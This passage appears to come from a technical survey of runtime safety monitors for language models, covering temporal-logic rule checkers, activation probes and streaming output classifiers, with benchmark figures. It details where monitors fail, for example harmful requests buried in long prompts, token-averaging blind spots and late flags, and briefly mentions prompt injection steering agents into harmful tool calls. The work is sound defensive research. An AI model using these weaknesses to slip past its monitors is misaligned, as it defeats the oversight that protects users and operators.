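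- **Prompting:** the monitor adds the remaining formula to the prompt in plain English and tells the model to double-check.
- **Substitution:** a second copy of the model, which has the rules but not the task, produces the next output.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these interventions with predictions three steps ahead and 40 runs per method in each environment. For every pairing of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and the agents' task performance did not fall significantly. The best intervention varied, so an operator would have to test all three on its own service.

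Sampling requires a lot of extra computation. Suppose the monitor draws five continuations of three steps each, and each step is a 500-token reply in the invented service. The model then generates 7,500 extra tokens for every 500 it sends, an overhead of 1,500%. Even if the five continuations run in parallel, three replies in a row take 30 seconds. Five samples also give only a rough estimate. If the true risk of a violation is 5%, there is a 77% chance that none of the five will contain one.

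The estimated risk may also differ from the agent's actual risk. The algorithm supplies empty inputs for future steps, so a sampled conversation contains no new message from the customer, who might have confirmed before the transfer. The experiments also sampled continuations at a higher temperature than the agent used for its real actions, which made the continuations more random.

Ferrando warns that querying a language model may be too slow for predictive monitors with strict time limits, and suggests smaller models or predictors prepared offline. One alternative is Pro2Guard, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) later renamed *ProbGuard*. It summarises an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state. This should take less computation at runtime than generating new text,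 but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the chain represents the agent's behaviour.

With tool calls, a monitor can often prevent a violation without predicting anything. The agent proposes each call before the software runs it, so the monitor can progress the formula on the proposed call and block it if the result is False. *AgentLTL* checks calls this way. *MENTOR* also gives the agent instructions for proceeding, such as which call has to come first. At the bank, a blocked transfer could prompt the assistant to ask for confirmation.

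### Rules written by domain experts

*RvLLM* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also combines a language model with formal logic, but its rules concern specialist knowledge instead of the order of events. An expert writes "if … then" rules and describes each term in plain English. One rule from Singapore's railway regulations is "InRailway(x) => not ChewGum(x)", which means that a person on railway premises must not chew gum.

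RvLLM works in four stages. First, a language model called the perception agent labels each term as true, false or unknown for each person or object in the text. RvLLM then converts the rules into a standard form, draws every conclusion it can and checks for contradictions. Finally, it queries the monitored model about any new conclusion. For example, if the model outputs that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, a rule about multiplication implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM then queries the model about whether this is true, and an answer of "no" contradicts the model's original output.

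In the railway test, a researcher spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 regulations. The test had 304 scenarios, 280 of which involved a violation. Each model judged the scenarios alone and then with RvLLM. In the combined runs, a scenario counted as flagged if either the model or RvLLM flagged it. The table shows results for four of the 13 models.

| Model | Recall alone | Recall with RvLLM | False positive rate alone | False positive rate with RvLLM | Seconds per scenario |
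|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen max | 56.2% | 86.1% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 3.00 |
| GPT 4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 8.7% | 3.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 0% | 17.4% | 2.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 13.0% | 17.4% | 15.84 |

Recall rose for all 13 models, by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points. Some gain was likely, because adding a second detector in this way can never lower recall. Asking the same model twice would have been a useful baseline. The false positive rates are rough because only 24 scenarios were harmless, but a rate of 17.4% would mean about 174,000 false alarms a day in the invented service.

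Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false positives mainly to mistakes by the perception agent, which has the same role as TRAC's labeller. The agent's quality also affected results in a test on mathematical inequalities, where RvLLM caught 52.2% of one model's wrong solutions with DeepSeek-V3 as the perception agent and 21.7% with Qwen 2.5 32B.

### Which policies suit a temporal monitor

Temporal monitors suit rules about order, permission, repetition and deadlines, such as "check the customer's identity before giving account details", "do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation" and "answer every request within three turns". These rules matter most for agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction planted in an email or web page can lead an agent to make a harmful sequence of tool calls, each of which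 looks ordinary. Tool calls are also easy to label, so the monitor comes closer to meeting the assumption of TRAC's soundness theorem.

Some of these rules need a richer logic than LTL. The bank's rule does not compare amounts, so the assistant could send $500 after a customer confirmed $50. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to data and time limits. A rule in this logic could require every transfer to match the amount and recipient of a confirmation given within the last ten minutes.

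Other policies depend mostly on the labeller. For "greet the customer warmly before discussing anything else", the monitor can check that the greeting comes first, but the labeller has to classify it as warm or not. The formula for "never give harmful instructions" is G(not harmful). Progression leaves it unchanged after each harmless event and turns it into False at the first harmful one, so the monitor's verdict repeats the labeller's. Temporal logic therefore doesn't help detect harm in a single passage, which requires a good classifier.

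## Building the activation monitor

An operator that runs its own model can use a probe to detect harmful content. The designer has to choose which layers and tokens the probe reads, how to combine scores across tokens, and how to train the probe to classify a reply while the model is still generating it.

### The linear probe

A linear probe computes a score for each token:

zₜ = w · xₜ + b

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The product w · xₜ multiplies each number in the vector by its weight and adds up the results. The score zₜ, called a logit, converts into a probability of harm:

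pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a logit of 4 to 98%, and a logit of −4 to 2%. In Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, each layer's vector has 5,376 numbers, so a probe on one layer has only 5,377 parameters.

To train the probe, a developer runs the model on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations, and finds the values of w and b that best predict the labels, without changing the model.

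The probe works only with the model that supplied those activations. Another model, or the same model after further training, may represent the same content with different activations, so an operator has to retest the probe after every model update and probably retrain it. A separate text classifier doesn't have this problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes designed to transfer from one model to another, which would remove some of the retesting and retraining.

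### Which layers to read

Middle layers are a good starting point for a probe that reads one layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. In the 80-layer model Llama 3.3 70B, the probes' accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) found the best results somewhat earlier in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Their linear probe's F1 score on harmful prompts was 85.2% at layer 10 and 83.2% at layer 20. A poor choice of layer can lower the score by a couple of points, so several layers are worth testing.

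A probe can also read many layers by joining their vectors into one. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

Reading every layer could require copying much more data out of the model. But the score is a sum, so the serving software could compute each layer's contribution as that layer runs and pass on one number per layer instead of the whole vector.

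Training is also harder with many layers. Cunningham and colleagues recomputed activations during training because they found that moving stored ones took far longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) read a single layer and saved its activations to disk instead. They recommend this approach, which let them try new probe designs quickly.

### Which tokens to read

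A probe that reads only the last token's activations can miss information from earlier in the text. Those activations can draw on everything before them, but they hold only a compressed version of it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that combining many positions recovers information that no single position retains. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, the last-token probe consistently performed poorly.

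Adding a suffix to the conversation can make the last token more informative. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question about whether the conversation contained harmful biological information and read the activations at the end of the question. This worked about as well as their best probe over all tokens. However, processing the extra text takes time and adds computation, which they estimated at roughly 3% of the model's own. During a reply, the operator would have to repeat this at every check. Probes that read each token as the model processes it avoid the extra work, but they produce hundreds of scores that the monitor has to combine.

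### Combining the token scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean of all the token scores. An exponential moving average gives more weight to recent tokens:

Eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁

The monitor then uses the highest value that the average reaches. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. It has two lists of weights, q and v, and computes

Σ e^(q · xₜ)(v · xₜ) / Σ e^(q · xₜ)

where v measures how harmful a token looks and q sets how much that token counts. Other rules take the highest single token score, or the highest mean over any window of consecutive tokens (the maximum of rolling means).

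These rules differ most when only a small part of a long text is harmful. Suppose each of the 50 consecutive tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −4. The table shows the combined score when the request is in a 100-token prompt and when it is in a 10,000-token prompt. The last column is for a harmless 10,000-token prompt in which one token scores 4. The moving average uses α = 0.5, the window has 10 tokens, and the attention probe gives each high-scoring token 20 times the weight of an ordinary one.

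| Rule | Harmful, 100 tokens | Harmful, 10,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | −3.96 | −4.00 |
| Attention | 3.62 | −3.27 | −3.98 |
| Highest moving average | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 | −3.20 |

The mean almost erases the request in the long prompt. Attention works well on the short prompt, but weighting the request's tokens 20 times as heavily isn't enough to offset 9,950 other tokens. The maximum detects the request in a prompt of any length, but the stray token also raises it. The highest moving average and the maximum of rolling means both score the harmful prompts well above the harmless one. The rolling means separate them by a wider margin, because the stray token raises the moving average to 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.

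Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much the averaging rule matters. They trained one kind of probe on the mean activation of each prompt, then tested it with both the mean and a moving average. With the mean, the probe did worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6% as much computation as the main model. With the moving average, its performance fell between those of classifiers that used 2% and 9%.

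McKenzie and colleagues obtained their best results with the mean, attention and a related rule that weights tokens by their own scores, rather than with rules that pick out a short passage. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its text. Their rolling means covered 40 tokens, compared with 16 in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) and 10 in Kramár and colleagues' work, so an operator should test different window lengths.

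Attention has also given mixed results. In one of the transfer tests in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, an attention probe roughly matched the mean on short replies but was much worse on long ones. The paper suggests that when harmful examples are rare in training, the probe has little data from which to learn which tokens to attend to. Balancing the classes reduced the gap but did not close it.

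An attention probe can run during a reply without revisiting earlier tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that when a new token arrives, its score A changes to

A + β(v · xₜ − A)

where β is the new token's share of all the weight so far. The monitor has to store only A and the total weight. For rolling means, it keeps the scores in the current window and the highest mean so far.

### Long prompts in Gemini

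Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their work informed the probes that Google later deployed. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts, and the harmless training traffic came from a different Google product than the harmless test traffic.

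Long prompts appeared only in the final test. The researchers made them by adding code from public repositories to a request, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The researchers also designed new probes for this problem. MultiMax has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds together the highest token score from each head. Another design computes an attention-weighted mean within each 10-token window and takes the highest mean.

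| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Rolling means with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
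| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The mean and attention probes looked usable on short attacks but missed most of the long ones. Probes that take a maximum found the long attacks but raised more false alarms, because every extra token is another chance for a high score. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Probes that combine rolling means with attention kept both error rates low. The test had 812 long harmless prompts, so 1.2% of them is only ten prompts, and small differences between the better probes may be due to chance.

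Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations no longer fit in the training chips' memory, so the researchers had to build a system to load them in pieces. Changing the aggregation rule gave a similar result using only short training prompts.

The researchers also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search tried about 2,500 designs and arrived by itself at one similar to MultiMax. The best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. This result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts, because the search used some long prompts to score its candidates.

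The rolling-means probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On an error measure that weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses, the probe scored 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The margins of error on these scores are wide.

On these results, the probe isn't accurate enough to refuse requests by itself. It flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms a day in the invented service. It also missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, while their best language model caught 55%. Both groups therefore use a probe to select cases for a language model to check.

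Better probe designs also do little to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor.

Kramár and colleagues monitored only prompts. They did not test whether a probe could flag a reply while the model was writing it. That task poses a different training problem.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

In most training data, one label covers a whole exchange, but during a reply the probe has to evaluate each prefix. Suppose two replies begin with the same 200 harmless words about fermentation, then one continues with a bread recipe and the other with instructions for growing a dangerous microbe. The whole second exchange is labeled "harmful", including those 200 harmless words.

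The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, is −ln p for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the predicted probability of harm. If a developer applies it to every token, the average penalty on the shared beginning is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probe towards 50% on text that is entirely harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues address this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with two changes to training. They first replace each token's logit with the mean over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

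sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

This smoothing reduces the effect of isolated spikes. If one token scores 12 and the other 15 each score −3, the mean is −2.06, so the probe still rates the passage as harmless. Smoothing also slows detection a little. If token scores jump from −4 to 4 when harm begins, the mean takes eight tokens to reach zero, or 160 milliseconds in the invented service. In deployment, Cunningham and colleagues use an exponential moving average because the monitor then stores only one number between tokens.

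Their other change is a softmax-weighted loss. It gives each position in the exchange a weight aₜ that grows with its smoothed score:

aₜ = e^(sₜ/τ) / Σ e^(sᵤ/τ)

The sum runs over all positions u in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The training loss is then the weighted sum of the cross-entropy penalties:

L = Σ aₜ × penalty(sₜ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. A very small τ puts almost all the weight on one position, while a very large τ weights all positions equally. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

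The next table applies this loss to four positions in an exchange.

| Position | Smoothed score | Weight | Penalty if the label is harmful | Penalty if the label is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.006 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.006 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.047 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.941 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Plain average | | | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.22 | 2.02 |

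If the exchange is harmful, the probe worked well, giving low scores to the opening and a high score once the harm appeared. The plain average loss is still large because of the low opening scores, while the weighted loss is small. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at position 4 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is more than three times the plain average. This weighting suits the monitor because a single flag can stop the rest of the reply.

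Each position's weight depends on how its score compares with the others, so scoring every position low does not avoid the loss. If a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −5, −5, −5 and −3, the last position gets 71% of the weight. Training then mostly raises the score that was already highest.

### What the ablations found

To test these choices, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None had contributed to the training data. The researchers set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point. They note that this may overstate the monitor's performance, since some harmful text could come before the flag.

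Removing parts of the design showed what each contributed. Attacks succeeded less often when the probe used either smoothing or the weighted loss, and least often when it used both. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or much longer ones.

The experiments also tested a loss based on the highest probability so far in the exchange. This resembles deployment, where one high score is enough to stop a reply, but each training step learns from only one position. A version that shifted gradually during training from ordinary token scores to this running maximum also did worse than the smoothed, softmax-weighted probe.

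The full probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost matched one three times that size, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier. This problem can be missed in an overall refusal rate of 0.1%, because most users of a general chatbot never ask about microbiology. An operator with many scientist users should separately measure the false positive rate on their requests.

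Probes often react to particular words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Attention can also cause false negatives. In a request about a signal jammer, the probe gave "jammer" a high harm score but put more attention weight on "research" and "purposes", so it rated the whole request as low-stakes.

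*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares several probes token by token, including one with sliding-window smoothing. Most flagged a harmless discussion of game strategy. Smoothing reduces the effect of a single alarming word, but it probably helps less with a legitimate passage full of technical terms, where many neighbouring tokens score highly. Adding such passages to the training data as harmless examples might help. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its performance.

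### Retraining the final layer

A designer who needs a stronger monitor than a linear probe can retrain part of the model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the final layer and trained the copy as a classifier. The earlier layers run once, and their output goes to both the original final layer and the copy, so the model's replies stay the same. The copy's input ends with a suffix with the question of whether the conversation is harmful, and the copy completes the answer with "harmful" or "not".

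The training set contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included some disguised in ways absent from the training data and 2,500 attacks written by people. Across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the single retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much computation as the main model. The researchers put the layer's computation at 4.25% of the main model's, but this figure is only illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential.

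Retraining more layers did not clearly help. Results with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers varied about as much as repeated runs of the same design.

The partly retrained models did worse than fully trained classifiers on data like their training set, even when they did equally well on unfamiliar test prompts. The researchers suggest that building on a larger model helped the partly retrained models generalise. A developer who compared designs only on familiar data could therefore reject a good monitor.

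Like the Gemini probes, these classifiers read only prompts. The suffix also adds some delay, because the main model has to process it.

### Polynomial probes

Oldfield and colleagues' truncated polynomial classifier is a linear probe with optional extra terms. It first averages the activations of all the prompt's tokens into one vector, m, and then computes

b + w · m + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ · m)² + Σ λ′ᵣ(u′ᵣ · m)³ + …

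up to the fifth power. Each sum has 64 parts, with its own learned vectors and coefficients.

In a linear probe, raising one number in the activation vector always moves the score in the same direction, but the squared terms let that number's effect depend on the others. When a prompt asked for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, one number in Gemma's activations raised the harm score in combination with two others and lowered it in combination with a fourth. Developers can calculate these contributions exactly, but each was at most about 0.005 out of a total score of 18.11, so they do little to help a person understand the score.

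The developer trains the monitor one power at a time, first fitting the linear probe, then keeping its weights fixed while fitting the squared terms, and so on. Every shortened version is therefore a working classifier, so the monitor can stop early at runtime. With a confidence setting of 0.1, for example, it stops if the estimated probability of harm is below 10% or above 90%, and otherwise adds the next power. On Gemma 3 27B, stopping early gave accuracy similar to the full polynomial while using only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

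The gain in accuracy was usually modest. The table compares F1 scores on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network similar in size to the polynomial.

| Monitored model | Linear probe | MLP probe | Polynomial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
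| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.5% |

The extra terms helped more with certain kinds of harm. On Gemma, they raised accuracy by almost 10 percentage points both for requests involving individuals' private information and for those involving stereotypes and discrimination. An operator mainly concerned with one of these categories has more reason to use the extra terms.

When Oldfield and colleagues tested the Gemma probes on another collection, ToxicChat, the linear probe flagged 12.5% of the prompts labelled harmless and the polynomial probe flagged 8.0%. They attribute many of these flags to different labelling standards. For example, the polynomial probe flagged a request for a love story "where the girl dies", which ToxicChat labels as harmless. A probe learns the definition of harm in its training labels, so those labels have to follow the operator's policy.

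The polynomial probe also takes the mean activation across all tokens as its input. A short harmful request in a long prompt therefore barely changes this input, and the probe's higher-order terms may not recover the information lost in averaging.

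## Building the output monitor

An output monitor uses far more compute than a probe, but it works with any main model, and the developer can make it as large as the budget allows. Before training it, the developer has to decide whether it reads the prompt as well as the reply, and how often it checks the reply.

### Whether to read the prompt

The same reply can be safe after one prompt and dangerous after another. "Yes, you can safely double that dose" is probably fine if the user asked about a vitamin C tablet, but it could kill someone who asked about paracetamol. A monitor that reads only the reply has to pass it in both cases or stop it in both. More generally, a prompt can change what the words in a reply mean.

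Anthropic's first-generation system used one classifier for the prompt and a smaller one for the reply alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with its prompt. It needed no special training, because a prompt classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 also worked well on whole exchanges. According to Anthropic, the change cut successful attacks by more than half in testing. The exchange classifier also refused 0.038% of production traffic, down from 0.073%. In the invented service, that would be 380 refusals a day instead of 730.

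The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the system it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the increase to the size of the classifier, a Haiku-sized model that read every reply. Reading the prompt adds little compute, because the classifier can process the prompt once and cache the result for later batches.

Access to the prompt also lets the classifier judge the prompt instead of the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested a classifier on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It got both replies right in only 13.9% of pairs, whereas random guessing would do so in 25%. A classifier that ignored the reply would get no pairs right, because it would always give both replies the same verdict. The below-chance score therefore suggests that this classifier relied heavily on the prompt, so it could flag a refusal because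 the user had asked for something harmful.

The cause was the training data, in which 97.8% of the 144,721 unsafe replies were harmful from the first token. The classifier could therefore do well in training by relying on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues then trained it on another 106,043 replies designed to address its mistakes. About half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. Averaging the classifier's weights from before and after this second round raised its mean F1 score on six tests from 72.8% to 83.6% and removed 38% of the false positives.

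### How often to give a verdict

The monitor can classify the output after every token, after every batch of tokens, or only once the reply is finished. *SentGuard* (2026) classifies it at the end of each sentence. A finished reply gives the classifier the most evidence, but it takes 10 seconds to arrive in the hypothetical service.

Frequent verdicts require a lot of computation if the classifier re-reads the reply from the beginning each time. If it checks a 500-token reply after every 32 tokens, it processes 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 500, for a total of 4,340 tokens, almost nine times the reply's length. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated this arrangement in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and found that it required much more computation as replies grew longer. Their streaming classifier processes each new token once and keeps its earlier computations, so its running time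 grew almost in proportion to the reply's length.

### Why training on complete replies is not enough

Some moderation tools take a classifier trained on complete replies and run it on the prefix, the part of the reply written so far. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how well this works. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on complete replies and tested them on both complete replies and prefixes. They also trained their own Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) for prefixes. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless replies flagged, followed by the share of harmful replies missed.

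| Model size | Trained and tested on complete replies | Trained on complete replies, tested on prefixes | SCM, tested on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2%, 5.5% | 12.4%, 9.4% | 3.9%, 4.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9%, 1.7% | 20.8%, 1.3% | 2.1%, 2.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 6.7%, 7.7% | 36.8%, 1.6% | 2.3%, 2.8% |

The largest ordinary classifier flagged more than a third of the harmless replies when run on prefixes, even though a reply counted as flagged only after ten of its prefixes had scored at least 0.9. It also did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter version on complete replies, so its training may explain part of the problem.

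An unfinished reply could still turn out to be harmful or harmless, and a classifier trained only on complete replies has not learned to keep its score low on such text.

Each additional verdict also adds a chance of error. If each verdict had an independent 0.1% chance of being a false alarm, a monitor that issued 500 verdicts per reply would wrongly flag 39% of harmless replies. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring prefixes get similar scores, but a classifier that is accurate when run once per reply can still raise too many false alarms when run at every token.

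### Labelling the point where harm begins

Output monitors have the same training problem as probes: most datasets label only the whole reply. One remedy is the softmax-weighted loss used for probes, but *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that this loss relies on the classifier's own scores, which may be badly wrong at the start of training. SingProbe therefore weights all tokens equally at first and shifts weight to the high-scoring ones only once the scores differ enough.

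The alternative is to find where the harm begins. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 exchanges with a label for every token. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers then labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and all other words as harmless. This method is crude because it gives "car" the same label as "steal" in a sentence about stealing a car, but it produced a better monitor than two subtler methods. One compared the word probabilities of a safety-trained model and an uncensored one, and the other had a language model delete the harmful words.

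Zhao and colleagues look for the first unsafe token in each reply:

1. They cut the reply after a token and have several models write continuations, called rollouts.
2. They check whether at least 85% of the completed replies are unsafe or controversial.
3. If so, a large language model judges the text up to the cut, with instructions not to predict what comes next.
4. The first token at which both checks indicate harm becomes the boundary. Tokens before it count as safe, and the rest take the reply's label.

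Step 3 is necessary because a harmless opening can have mostly harmful continuations. The rollouts take a lot of compute. To label one 500-token reply with 16 continuations per prefix, a developer would generate 8,000 continuations, or about 2 million tokens. In their second round of training, Lenin and colleagues avoided this search by generating replies with a known turning point.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

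SCM is a Qwen2.5 model with two outputs during training: a score for each token and a score for the whole reply. The training loss includes a penalty for disagreement between them,

−ln(1 − h + hm)

where h is the predicted probability that the whole reply is harmful and m is the highest probability for any token. If h is 0.9 and m is only 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If both are 0.9, it is 0.09. The penalty therefore pushes the model to identify at least one harmful token in any reply that it considers harmful. Without it, the 7-billion version missed 7.6% of harmful replies instead of 2.8%, although it flagged only 0.7% of harmless ones instead of 2.3%.

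In deployment, SCM uses only the token scores and stops the reply once k tokens have scored above a threshold. With k = 1, it stops at the first such token. As Li and colleagues raised k towards 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Their main results use k = 4.

SCM stopped harmful replies after an average of 18% of their tokens. In the invented service, that is 90 tokens, or 1.8 seconds. SCM's false positive rate of 2.3% would mean about 23,000 false alarms a day there. But the rate may be lower on ordinary traffic, because more than a third of the harmless replies in FineHarm answer harmful prompts.

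*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt these results. Human annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 replies, and SCM tended to stop before that token. SCM's F1 score for harmful replies was 97.2% on FineHarm but between 59.8% and 83.4% on three other datasets. The paper promotes a competing method, which needs no token labels because it reads features inside a classifier trained on complete replies. That method's advantage in average F1 over the best streaming model comes almost entirely from one of the three datasets.

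### One reply under three values of k

Consider a reply with 12 sentences of 20 tokens each. For eight sentences it explains how to recognise scam emails. At token 161, it begins writing a scam email for the user to send. The monitor's threshold is 0.7, and these are the first five tokens to exceed it:

| Token | Sentence | Score | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 3 | 0.74 | Harmless advice containing the word "steal" |
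| 112 | 6 | 0.81 | Harmless advice containing the word "password" |
| 166 | 9 | 0.88 | Scam email |
| 169 | 9 | 0.93 | Scam email |
| 170 | 9 | 0.96 | Scam email |

A second reply has the same first eight sentences but ends with further harmless advice. After token 112, only token 205, the word "fraud", exceeds the threshold. Assume that the service sends each token immediately and that the monitor takes no time to run.

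| k | Reply that turns harmful | Tokens of the scam email sent | Reply that stays harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops at token 47 | 0 | Stops at token 47 |
| 3 | Stops at token 166 | 6 | Stops at token 205 |
| 5 | Stops at token 170 | 10 | Runs to the end |

Raising k from 3 to 5 prevents the false alarm but lets four more harmful tokens through, a delay of 80 milliseconds. With k = 1, the monitor reacts to a harmless word in both replies. A test that scores whole replies would still count the stop in the first reply as an early success, since the monitor had seen only 20% of the tokens. SCM's average of 18% may include such stops.

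The count never goes down, so stray tokens accumulate. A harmless reply four times as long, with stray tokens at the same rate, would contain about 12 of them, so even k = 5 would stop it. But k = 5 would also miss a short harmful reply with only four high-scoring tokens.

### Qwen3Guard's streaming model

Zhao and colleagues' streaming model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has one output that classifies the prompt and another that classifies each token of the reply. The labels are safe, unsafe and controversial, and the operator decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe. The model flags a reply when two consecutive tokens count as unsafe. In the example, this rule would stop the harmful reply at token 170 and pass the harmless one, no matter how many isolated tokens in it counted as unsafe.

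The rule would probably work less well for SCM, because SCM's training labels treat words such as "the" and "of" as harmless, and these often separate the harmful ones. It also needs two tokens, so it cannot stop a one-token reply. Lenin and colleagues therefore stop a reply when two consecutive tokens score at least 0.7 or a single token scores at least 0.975.

On English replies, the 8-billion-parameter streaming model averaged an F1 score of 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for the version that reads complete replies. To measure timing, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies. The streaming model's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. It did worse on 569 samples that included a model's written reasoning, detecting the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

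The test of 813 replies barely measures how well a monitor detects harm that begins late. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, note that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the replies. A monitor that flagged every reply at its second token would therefore score about 91%, better than Qwen3Guard-Stream. *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces a benchmark, SingStreamBench, that also tests whether a monitor avoids flagging harmless openings.

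A monitor can flag the right sentence but act after the user has already learned something useful. Anthropic's researchers checked how often this happened with the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues later replaced. They took 10,000 full replies from jailbreak attempts and cut them off where the output classifier would have stopped them. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts and acted too late in only 1.17%.

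### StreamGuard's forecasts

Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard estimates how harmful the reply is likely to become. For each training prefix, four language models write four continuations each, and an existing safety classifier scores the 16 completed replies from 0 to 1. The target for the prefix is the mean:

v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. A sentence that introduces dangerous instructions can therefore have a high target before the reply contains any instructions. The end of the reply gets its actual label. To save computation, the researchers label later tokens more sparsely than the opening. Labelling each of the first 64 tokens and then every fourth one worked as well as their denser schedule.

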